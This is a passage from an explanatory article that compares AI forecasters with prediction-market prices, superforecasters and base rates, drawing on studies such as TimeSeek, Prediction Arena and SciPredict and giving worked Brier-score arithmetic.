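| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Blend of the two | 0.106 |

The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. A weighted average of the two, with about one-third of the weight on the AI and two-thirds on the market price, beat both. To keep the test fair, the researchers set the weights for each question to those that would have scored best on the other questions.

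A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose event A happens and event B does not.

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 5% | 0.081 |
| AI forecaster | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Two-thirds market, one-third AI | 70% | 20% | 0.065 |

The AI is clearly worse overall because its forecast for B is poor. But the market's larger error is on A, where the AI does well. Compared with the market alone, the blend loses some accuracy on B but gains more on A.

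The general rule extends the arithmetic of averaging two people's forecasts. Let M be the market's score, A the AI's score and w the weight on the AI, and let D be the average squared gap between their forecasts. The blend then scores

(1 − w)M + wA − w(1 − w)D.

The last term is the benefit from disagreement. Even if the AI is worse than the market, some blend of their forecasts will beat the market as long as A − M is smaller than D. In the example, A − M is 0.049 and D is 0.146. For the AIA Forecaster, A − M was 0.015, and its published scores and weights imply that D was about 0.044, which means its forecast typically differed from the price by roughly 20 percentage points. If an AI copies the market price exactly, D is zero and blending its forecast with the price changes nothing.

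*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports that combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved predictions, in this case on markets about which words will come up in companies' earnings calls. The test used past markets of one unusual type, so the gain may not carry over to other markets.

Where the AI is already ahead of the market, adding the market price to its forecast may help little. The AIA Forecaster beat the market on the 76 ForecastBench market questions. The best weights for blending the two gave the AI 87%, and the blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI's own 0.075. But with so few questions, the confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 42% to 100%. The AIA Forecaster was also slightly ahead on the 64 live markets from August 2025, with 0.100 against 0.111, but that sample is too small to tell the two apart.

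Some AI developers cite their profits as evidence that they have already beaten the markets. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and similar systems were competing for the rest. Large profits are compatible with a tiny average edge, because a trader can skip any market where the price looks right. Suppose prices are accurate on 95 markets out of 100 and 20 points off on the other five. An AI that corrected those five and matched the market price on the rest would have an expected edge of only 0.002 across all 100, but it could make good money by betting on the five.

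### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times tested AI on interest rates, one of the most heavily traded subjects. It compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. This was also a backtest, with controls to keep later information out. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched but did not beat the market.

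The AI's written reasoning helps explain the tie. A week before the September 2025 meeting, the AI started from the forecasts of Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. For the April 2026 meeting, it described relying heavily on trackers of market prices. A forecaster that starts from the market's forecast and changes it little will usually score about the same as the market. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

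Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices on these decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards an end to the Federal Reserve's rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment also compared its own forecasts with Polymarket's on 25 central bank decisions and reported in *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* that its forecasts did better.

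Good Judgment sells these forecasts, but the newspaper's figures provide an outside check. The differences in score are small. Before the September 2025 cut, the market probability was already in the low 90s, so the superforecasters' certainty improved their score relative to the market's by less than 0.01. The AI's test also covered only a dozen or so decisions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in skill.

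### How much room is left at the top?

The superforecasters' record suggests that forecasters can beat even a busy market's price. Whether AI can far outdo the best human forecasters is more controversial. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can't, at least on geopolitical events such as elections.

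They think computers beat people so heavily at chess because speed matters there, and that speed matters much less in most real-world work. They argue that people in many fields are already close to the best possible accuracy, because most of the remaining error comes from events being partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools.

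If p is the forecast probability and q is the true one, the expected Brier score is the sum of (p − q)², which comes from the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q), which comes from chance. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the best human teams have already made the first part small. But nobody can observe q. What looks like chance to one forecaster may be predictable to another who knows more or reasons better, so a plateau in human scores doesn't show where the limit is.

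Daniel Reeves also expects AI forecasting to be only slightly superhuman in the next couple of years. He points to a 2010 study of American football, baseball and film revenues, in which he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, so he thinks a plateau in forecasting would be little evidence about AI in general.

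In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a reply to Reeves on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best human forecasters. He argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even. In the sports data, markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time would give. On Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, the Pro forecasters' scores were 0.13 better than that baseline.

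Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In football games between a winning team and a losing one, they found that the markets still had only a small advantage over a simple model based on past results. Alexander's comparison shows that geopolitical events are more predictable than football, but not how much of the remaining error anyone could remove. Answering 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros' score was about 0.12, which could come mostly from chance or mostly from human error.

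Alexander tries three analogies to estimate the limit. He uses a rough scale on which professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He then imagines a market where skilled human traders give a 50% chance to an event that will happen.

| If AI's remaining gain over people is like the gain from... | AI's highest score | AI's average forecast for the event |
|---|---|---|
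| a simple statistical model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| top human chess to the best possible chess | 85 | 62% |

An AI that achieves an average improvement of 4 to 12 points would often disagree sharply with the market, because the average includes questions on which even a very good forecaster moves the wrong way. If the AI is well calibrated, an average forecast of 54% on events that happen means an edge of 0.02 over the market, which requires forecasts that typically differ from the market's 50% by about 14 points. An average of 62% means an edge of 0.06, which requires a typical difference of about 24 points.

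The analogies are only educated guesses. Alexander estimated some of the scores roughly, and he accepts that the real limit could be very different. The chess comparison is the most generous of the three and probably the weakest, because chess players can see the whole position, while an election depends on facts that no forecaster can look up.

Tournament results can't settle the argument yet. Metaculus's bot team finished almost level with the Pros in both of the 2026 seasons that Wilson compares. Two near-ties in a row could mean that AI has permanently plateaued at the human level, or that it is improving steadily and happens to be passing through that level. In July 2026, Alexander expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive within two. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would have to beat a team of trained people with good tools. A clear lead over a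 busy market would not be enough, since superforecasters already seem to have one on interest rates.

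## Do AI forecasters do better where few people trade?

A thinly traded market should be easier to beat than a busy one, because fewer people have had a reason to correct its price. The best evidence so far shows that AI models forecast better than the market price in young markets and in markets where the price is near 50%. These markets are often thinly traded, but not always, and the results are less encouraging when markets are sorted by trading volume.

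### Young markets and undecided markets

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) followed 150 Kalshi markets from opening to closing. The markets dated from October 2025 to January 2026, with 30 each from politics, sports, economics, science and technology, and finance. Most were small, with a median trading volume of $35,000, although the largest reached $41.3 million.

The researchers chose five points in each market, at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the time between opening and closing. Ten language models forecast every market at each point, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. Because this was a backtest, the researchers restricted searches to pages from before the forecast date. They also withheld the market price so that no model could copy it.

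They measured skill as 1 − A/M, where A is the model's Brier score and M is the market price's. This is the edge divided by the market's own score. A skill of +0.10 means that the model's Brier score was 10% lower than the market's, and −0.10 means that it was 10% higher. These are the results with web search:

| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the price |
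|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (just after opening) | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | 0 of 10 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | 0 of 10 |
| 99% (just before closing) | −0.829 | −0.960 | 0 of 10 |

Lee and colleagues also grouped the same forecasts by market price.

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the price |
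|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% (toss-ups) | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 of 10 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | 0 of 10 |

Claude's strong disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. When its forecast was more than 20 points from the market price, Claude was right 81% of the time if the price was a toss-up and 20% of the time if the price was near-certain.

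Part of the collapse comes from how the skill score is calculated. Suppose the market price is exactly right and a model is 8 percentage points off. The model's expected Brier score is 0.0064 worse than the market's, whatever the price. If the true chance is 50%, the market's expected score is 0.25 and the model's skill is about −0.03. If the true chance is 2%, the market's expected score is about 0.02, and the same 8-point error gives a skill of −0.33. The large negative numbers near closing and on near-certain markets therefore make the models look worse than they were.

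Claude's skill of +0.301 on toss-ups is large. Well-calibrated prices between 40 and 60% score about 0.25, so that skill is an edge of about 0.075. An expected edge can't exceed the square of the price's error, so those prices would typically have to be off by at least 27 points. An event priced at 50%, for example, would really have had about a 23% or 77% chance. Either the prices contained very little information or something else made Claude look better than it was.

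Luck is one possible explanation for Claude's edge, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals that would help rule it out. Each model's 750 forecasts cover only 150 outcomes, and a market that stayed near 50% for months could appear several times among the 129 toss-ups. The margin of error on Claude's edge would be roughly 0.04 if the toss-ups were 129 separate markets, but roughly 0.09 if they were 26 markets that appeared about five times each. In the second case, the whole edge could be chance.

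Leakage is another possible explanation. If an imperfect date filter lets search results reveal the outcome, a model gains most while the price is still near 50% and almost nothing once traders also know the answer. But leaked search results can't explain everything, because just after markets opened, GPT-5.2 did better without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085).

The results also varied by subject. Claude beat the price in sports (+0.294) and economics (+0.163) but lost in science and technology (−0.154), politics (−0.379) and finance (−0.609). All ten models lost in politics and finance. Search helped every model in sports and economics, but it made seven of the ten worse in politics. GPT-5.2 almost tied with the political markets without search (−0.005) and fell to −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that traders in politics and finance rely more on information that is hard to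 find on the public web. These differences between subjects are the least certain in the study because each subject had only 30 outcomes.

### Undecided markets with plenty of trading

The price-level pattern also appears on ForecastBench, where the markets are actively traded and most AI entries do worse than the price. Dominus sorted the benchmark's resolved market forecasts by how far the price was from 50%. The average entry's edge was 0.035 higher in the group closest to 50% than in the group farthest from it. This edge is a plain difference between Brier scores, so it isn't magnified the way the skill score is.

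Among the 90 entries that beat the price or statistically tied with it, the difference was only 0.013. Weaker forecasters therefore show the pattern more strongly, perhaps partly because they hedge. A model that rarely forecasts below 15% makes a small error when the true chance is 45% and a large one when traders have correctly put the chance at 1%.

Kalshi's markets on the words companies use in earnings calls show only a hint of the same pattern. *Forecasting Future Language*, which has a Kalshi employee among its authors, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 of these markets, using prices from a week before each call.

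| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as well, and instructions to revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

The blend improved on the price by only 0.001. The revised forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets. In the 38 where the price was between 50 and 70%, the model was closer to the outcome 22 times, but coin flips would do at least that well about one time in five. In the other 32, the model was closer only six times.

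### Sorting markets by trading volume

Age and price are only indirect signs of thin trading. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked at trading volume directly. Six models used summaries of recent news to forecast 53 live Polymarket markets every day from late July to mid-September 2025. Halldórsson divided the markets into three groups by final trading volume and compared the models' forecasts with the market price at the beginning, middle and end of the period.

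The market price was more accurate than the models' forecasts in all nine comparisons, by more than chance would explain. The models' median Brier score was only 0.003 to 0.005 worse than the price's in the low-volume markets, but typically more than 0.07 worse in the others.

Halldórsson's thesis is good evidence that AI forecasters don't automatically have an advantage in thin markets. It is weaker evidence about today's best systems, because the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and each volume group had only about 18 markets. The small gap between model and market scores in thin markets is also ambiguous. If many of those markets were near-certain, the gap would be tiny even if their prices were excellent. For example, if the price is 2%, a model gives 7%, and the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by 0.0045, which is within the range Halldórsson found.

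Halldórsson also found that the gap stayed fairly stable from beginning to end, with no collapse like the one in TimeSeek. But the first forecasts date from the start of data collection, which may have been long after a market opened, so the thesis could easily have missed the early period when TimeSeek's models were ahead.

Questions in busy markets may also be harder. Li and colleagues divided Polymarket questions into thirds by trading volume. Without search tools, all four Claude models forecast events after their training cut-off less accurately on the heavily traded questions than on the lightly traded ones. Some of an AI's disadvantage in busy markets could therefore come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the skill of the traders.

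In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven matched each of 15 models with prices from the date its training data ended. The prices came from Manifold, where people trade with play money. The early prices were much less accurate, scoring about 0.23 for models whose data ended in 2023 and 0.13 for those whose data ended in August 2025 (lower is better).

The models were less accurate than even the weaker prices, though the gap was smaller. Models with data up to September 2024 or earlier had Brier scores 1.6 to 1.9 times the market's, while models with later data had scores 2.0 to 2.6 times the market's. However, none of the models could search the web, and all of them scored worse than answering 50% to every question would have, so these results are weak evidence of how a system with search would do against a young market.

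### Three explanations for an edge

If an AI beats the price in a thin market, it may have used information that none of the traders had seen, such as a court filing or a local newspaper story.

Another possibility is that the market price is stale or noisy. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a stale price as one that stays the same despite public news that should plausibly change the probability. A thin market's price can also be noisy, because a single careless trade may move it a long way.

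Or the number of traders may be irrelevant. Thin markets may be more likely to have prices near 50%, a long time left to run, or questions that suit a language model.

An AI can have a larger edge where the market price is less accurate, even if its own forecasts are no better there, because its expected edge is the price's squared error minus its own. Suppose an AI is typically 15 points off in both busy and thin markets. If the busy market's price is 5 points off, the AI's edge there is 0.0025 − 0.0225 = −0.02. If the thin market's price is 20 points off, its edge there is 0.04 − 0.0225 = +0.0175.

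A new Manifold market starts at 50% unless its creator chooses another number, so before anyone trades, the price isn't a crowd forecast. Kalshi prices come from traders' offers, but when there are very few offers, they may contain little more information than Manifold's starting price. In TimeSeek, 73% of the markets resolved No. If the toss-ups resolved No at the same rate, someone who answered 27% to all of them without reading the questions would score 0.197, against 0.25 for a price of 50%. That is a skill of +0.21, about the same as GPT-5.2's +0.217.

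Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, found that prices lagged behind the news in Kalshi's markets on 1,438 NBA basketball games. For each minute, they estimated a team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score, the time left and other public facts. When this estimate rose by 10 points in a minute, the market price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute. After a 10-point shortfall, the price typically made up 4.6 points within five minutes, not counting movement justified by later play.

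The shortfall was larger in thin markets. Traders in busy markets reacted quickly to conspicuous events such as a change of lead, but prices in thin markets adjusted less fully to the same events. This is direct evidence that thin trading makes prices slower to reflect public information. But the delays lasted minutes, in a sport where everyone can see the score. They don't show that prices in thin political markets are out of date for days, as they would need to be for an AI that reads the news to beat them.

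### What would tell the explanations apart

The basketball study suggests a test for AI forecasts. Record the market price b and the AI's forecast f at the same moment, note a later price b′, and estimate the number ρ in

b′ − b = ρ(f − b) + noise.

If the price already reflected everything in the AI's forecast, the forecast would not help predict the next price move, and ρ would be about zero. Suppose the AI says 70% when the price is 50%, and in such cases the price later averages 56%. Then ρ is 0.3, and the AI's forecast contained information that the price lacked. The test needs care in thin markets, where bets by the AI, or by rival bots that use the same underlying model, can push the price towards the AI's forecast.

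A positive ρ doesn't show that the AI's forecast contained any special information. To test for this, a researcher could replace the forecast with a much simpler estimate, such as the average price over the past week, the past frequency of similar events or the price on a busier exchange. If the market price moves just as strongly towards the simple estimate, the price was stale or noisy and almost any sensible forecaster would have gained. In Angelini and De Angelis's study, the live price drifted towards the estimate from a fairly simple statistical model, even though both had a Brier score of 0.164.

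Testing whether thin trading matters requires comparing thinly and heavily traded markets with similar prices, subjects and time left to run. If the AI's edge at a price of 50% is as large in markets with $5 million traded as in those with $5,000, thin trading isn't the cause.

Lee and colleagues have published their data, including prices at all five moments, so anyone could check whether prices a quarter of the way through had moved towards the forecasts Claude made just after opening. But 150 markets are probably too few to compare markets with different trading volumes well at each price level.

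For now, bad prices seem to explain TimeSeek's early results better than superior knowledge on the models' part. Seven of the ten models beat the toss-up prices, including some that did badly overall, and a fixed guess of 27% might have beaten those prices too. Claude's higher score on toss-ups may partly reflect real insight, but it is hard to say how much without a confidence interval.

### Profits from small markets

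Trading profits are more dramatic evidence. The founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months multiplied the money about 57,000 times. If every price were fair, no betting strategy could have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of such a gain, so luck alone is a poor explanation. People whose bots lose money rarely publicize it, so the successes we hear about are a biased sample. But tens of thousands of people would have had to repeatedly bet nearly their whole stake for one such success to be likely by chance.

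Smaller gains are much easier to get by luck. Another founder told Astral Codex Ten about beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. If prices are fair, a trader with no skill can have an 80% chance of making 25% by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything.

The size of thin markets limits how much anyone can earn from them. Suppose an AI correctly puts an event at 70% when the price is 50 cents, and other traders are offering 1,000 contracts at prices spread evenly between 50 and 70 cents. If it buys them all, it pays 60 cents on average for contracts worth 70 cents, for an expected profit of $100. The price has then risen to 70 cents, so it can't expect to profit from buying more.

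Astral Codex Ten describes the same limit for human traders, who may spend hours finding and studying a market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. It would need to bet on many to reach $2 million, which is the entire trading volume of about 57 markets of TimeSeek's median size. Another seven months at the same growth rate would have produced more than $100 billion, far more than these markets could pay out.

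Large profits of this kind suggest that many small markets have had bad prices and that AI is good at finding them. AI's advantage may be that it can search continuously, so the profits don't show that it has better judgement than a skilled person looking at the same market.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed list of 29 series of markets, on subjects from share indices to the weather. Each model could put at most 15% of its account into any one market. The paper reports the results of every model they tested, so survivorship bias is not a problem.

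For the last four weeks, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market they liked.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Kalshi trades | Return on Polymarket | Polymarket trades | Share of settled Polymarket bets that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (preview) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 | 43.5% |
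| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0% | 0 | none settled |

All six lost heavily on Kalshi, but their average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. They traded much less on Polymarket and for half as long, so they had less opportunity to lose money. They may also have chosen better markets or found better prices there, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two.

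Claude Opus 4.5 forecast better than the price in TimeSeek's young markets, but it lost a quarter of its money here. These results are compatible because Claude's advantage in TimeSeek disappeared by the middle of a market's life, and over all five moments it was slightly worse than the price (−0.068). A trader who bets often in all kinds of markets also pays trading costs on each bet.

Those costs can be large. A market's bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and its ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between them is often 2 to 5 cents on a contract that pays $1. They valued each account at bid prices, so a model that bought at 50 cents when the bid was 48 had already lost 2 cents. In the basketball markets, prices moved on average about 0.4 cents in the direction Angelini and De Angelis predicted, but anyone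 who traded on this by buying at the ask and selling at the bid would have lost about 1.2 cents per contract.

Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models imaginary money to trade for three days, and one gained 6% on Polymarket. But the simulation filled every order, while the models trading live often failed to trade because nobody would accept their price. Simulated profits are therefore especially doubtful in markets with few traders.

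In Halldórsson's simulation, a statistical blend of the models' forecasts and the market price made almost 10 cents per contract on the markets used to fit it, but that result did not hold on markets not used to fit it.

### Profit and accuracy

Even real profits and losses are a poor measure of accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that these results also reflect timing, bet size and willingness to take risks.

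A trader can make money with very inaccurate probabilities, as long as they are on the correct side of the price. Suppose the price is 50% and the true chance is 55%. An AI that forecasts 99% will buy, and before costs it can expect to make 5 cents per contract. But its expected edge in Brier score is about −0.19, meaning its forecast is far less accurate than the price. A second AI that forecasts 54% is nearly right and has a small positive edge, but it may still make no money, because a gap of a few cents between bid and ask would cancel the gain.

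An accurate forecaster can still lose money by betting too much on each trade. For example, a trader might buy ten contracts in a row at 50 cents, each with a true 60% chance of paying $1, and win six of them. Staking 20% of their money each time would leave the trader 22% ahead, while staking half each time would leave them 29% behind with the same forecasts.

Some profits don't require a forecast of the event. Zhang and colleagues told the models that they could bet on the outcome or trade on short-term price movements and sell before the market settled. A trader can also buy a contract on one exchange and sell the same one for more on another.

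The share of winning bets is no better a measure. Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets on Polymarket but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won about one in ten and almost broke even. A contract that costs 90 cents wins far more often than one that costs 5 cents, but earns much less when it does.

A founder who wanted to prove an AI's accuracy could publish a time-stamped probability and the market price for every market the AI considered, including those where it didn't bet. Anyone could then calculate its edge in thin and busy markets separately, and see whether prices later moved toward its forecasts.

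## What happens on niche questions that no crowd has studied?

Most questions people want answered have no prediction market. Nobody trades on whether a small charity's project will work or whether a supplier will get its permit on time. AI forecasts may be most useful here because human superforecasters cost so much. According to Astral Codex Ten, consulting them means finding them, agreeing with them on exactly what the question means, and waiting weeks while they research it, for tens of thousands of dollars. An AI forecast takes five minutes and costs $8, so 2,500 of them cost as much as one $20,000 panel. Only a few institutions hire such panels, and only for a few very important questions, so the alternative to an AI forecast is usually somebody's guess or no forecast at all.

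A low price is not evidence that a forecast is accurate, and nobody can calculate an AI's edge over a crowd without the crowd's score. Researchers have to compare the AI with something else, and their choice can determine the result.

### Substitutes for a crowd

Suppose an AI scores 0.15 on a set of questions, 30% of which resolve Yes. The same forecasts have an edge of 0.10 over answering 50% every time, but only 0.06 over answering 30% every time, which scores 0.21. If a panel of superforecasters would have scored 0.13, the AI's edge over them is −0.02.

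The easiest substitute for a crowd forecast is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but it depends on which events count as similar. To estimate the chance that a project will halve the number of colds, a researcher could count past attempts at a cold vaccine, which have failed for 50 years, or past campaigns against infectious diseases in general, some of which succeeded. These give very different base rates, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the answers can make the AI look good or bad.

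A simple statistical model, such as an average of earlier results, leaves less room for choice. But it needs a series of comparable cases, which a niche question often lacks, and it ignores everything particular to the case. Beating it shows that the AI learned something from those details, though a person who read them might have learned as much.

Commissioned experts read the details, but they are often poor forecasters and may have a stake in the answer. A small recruited panel averages out some individual mistakes. If five people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Specialists who trained on the same literature tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. Panels also differ widely in effort, so an AI that beats five people who spent nine minutes each on a question may still lose to five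 who spent a week.

### Writing and settling questions automatically

Even with a good comparison, a useful test needs hundreds of questions, which people normally write and resolve by hand. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, used language models to do both in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026).

Their system started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly recent news articles, along with notes on the revenue of large American companies. AI agents with web search turned these into 14,073 draft questions, then added precise rules for resolving them. Without search, the models wrote questions that sounded reasonable but were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when the organisers had moved it to 2026. Other agents then rated each question, and the system kept only those with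 the top rating for quality, for clarity and for whether an AI could later find the answer. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

Some questions were too niche for any market to list, such as whether at least eight new F-16s would physically arrive in Bulgaria by the end of 2025. Others were about subjects many people were already following, such as American measles cases or a government shutdown. The scores therefore cover both niche and familiar questions.

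Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted 112 (75%). They judged 25 trivial or uninteresting, and 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and the other two were answers to questions that should have been cancelled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

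The forecasts used web research from October 2025, before most of the answers existed.

| Forecaster | Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |
| 30% on every question | about 0.207 | |

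The last row is a fair base rate because anyone could have known in advance that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. In this set, 29% did. All five models beat the base rate, and the stronger models beat the weaker ones. The models still put too much probability on Yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. On a random sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received research and forecasts on three to five sub-questions.

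No people forecast these questions, so we can't tell from this test whether the models were better than a person who spent an hour on each. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a big institution announces a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" is almost always No. A forecaster who knows that bureaucracies are slow would do well on those questions without any research.

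The ranking has a weakness too, because Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main judge of the answers. If it tends to assume that an event it can't find didn't happen, it could make that mistake in October and again in January, and the second mistake would mark the first one correct. With two wrong answers per 100, this could shift a score by at most about 0.02. Nearly all the errors would have to favour Gemini to explain its 0.015 lead over GPT-5, which is unlikely, but a judge from another company would remove the doubt.

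Obscure questions are the hardest to settle this way. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of news is good evidence for No. A lack of news is much weaker evidence on whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. That answer is in a database that the agents found hard to search, and the Gemini agents got the question wrong.

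*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) avoids the search for answers by having a language model read a news article and write questions whose one-to-three-word answers appear in it. The forecaster must then answer using only knowledge from before the article was published. This method is fast and cheap, but it only produces questions about what journalists thought worth reporting, and any test on past events risks leaking the answers to the forecaster.

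### Predicting research results

Unpublished research is a good source of niche questions. Few people outside a laboratory have thought about what its next experiment will show, and the result is often known within months. Specialists can also make forecasts to compare with the AI's.

AI's best result against specialists was in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts published in a journal in 2023, each paired with a version rewritten to give a substantially different result. The models and the neuroscientists had to pick the real abstract. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item were right 66.2% of the time.

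The models probably had not memorized the abstracts. Luo and colleagues found none of the statistical signs that memorized text usually leaves, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, which had had less time to circulate. However, scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so even its background sentences may contain hints that someone forecasting a real experiment from only its plan would not have.

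In social science, AI has roughly matched pooled human forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's forecasts with those of 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

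*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, is much broader, with 70 American survey experiments and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans with and without each treatment, and used the difference as the forecast of the treatment's effect. These forecasts were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects overall. The correlation was 0.90 on unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, so memory doesn't explain the result.

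However, correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are the right size. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the real effects but are twice as large. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, so its forecasts would help a campaign choose between messages but would exaggerate the benefit of paying for the best one.

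The natural sciences have been harder for both AI models and experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models without web search on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. The models scored between 14 and 26%, and experts in the matching subfields scored about 20%. These scores are better than they look, because most of the questions asked for a number or a written answer. But 40% were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would earn 10 to 13% overall. If a few of the results were in the newest models' training data, that would only have raised their scores.

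The experts were clearly better than the models at knowing when they could answer. When they rated an outcome as impossible to predict without doing the experiment, they were right about 5% of the time, and when they rated it very predictable, about 80%. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Such uninformative ratings are a serious problem on a niche question, where the user may have only the AI's own confidence to go on. The models did better on questions the experts had rated predictable, so one simple improvement might be to ask an expert whether a question is answerable and leave the answer to the AI.

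Good tests of this kind are expensive. *SciPredict* cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

### Machine-learning ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked a small panel to predict which of two AI research methods would do better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds voted on each of 45 pairs of methods, spending about nine minutes per answer. Their majority was right on 22 pairs, no better than tossing a coin. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected to a search tool for older papers got 29 right.

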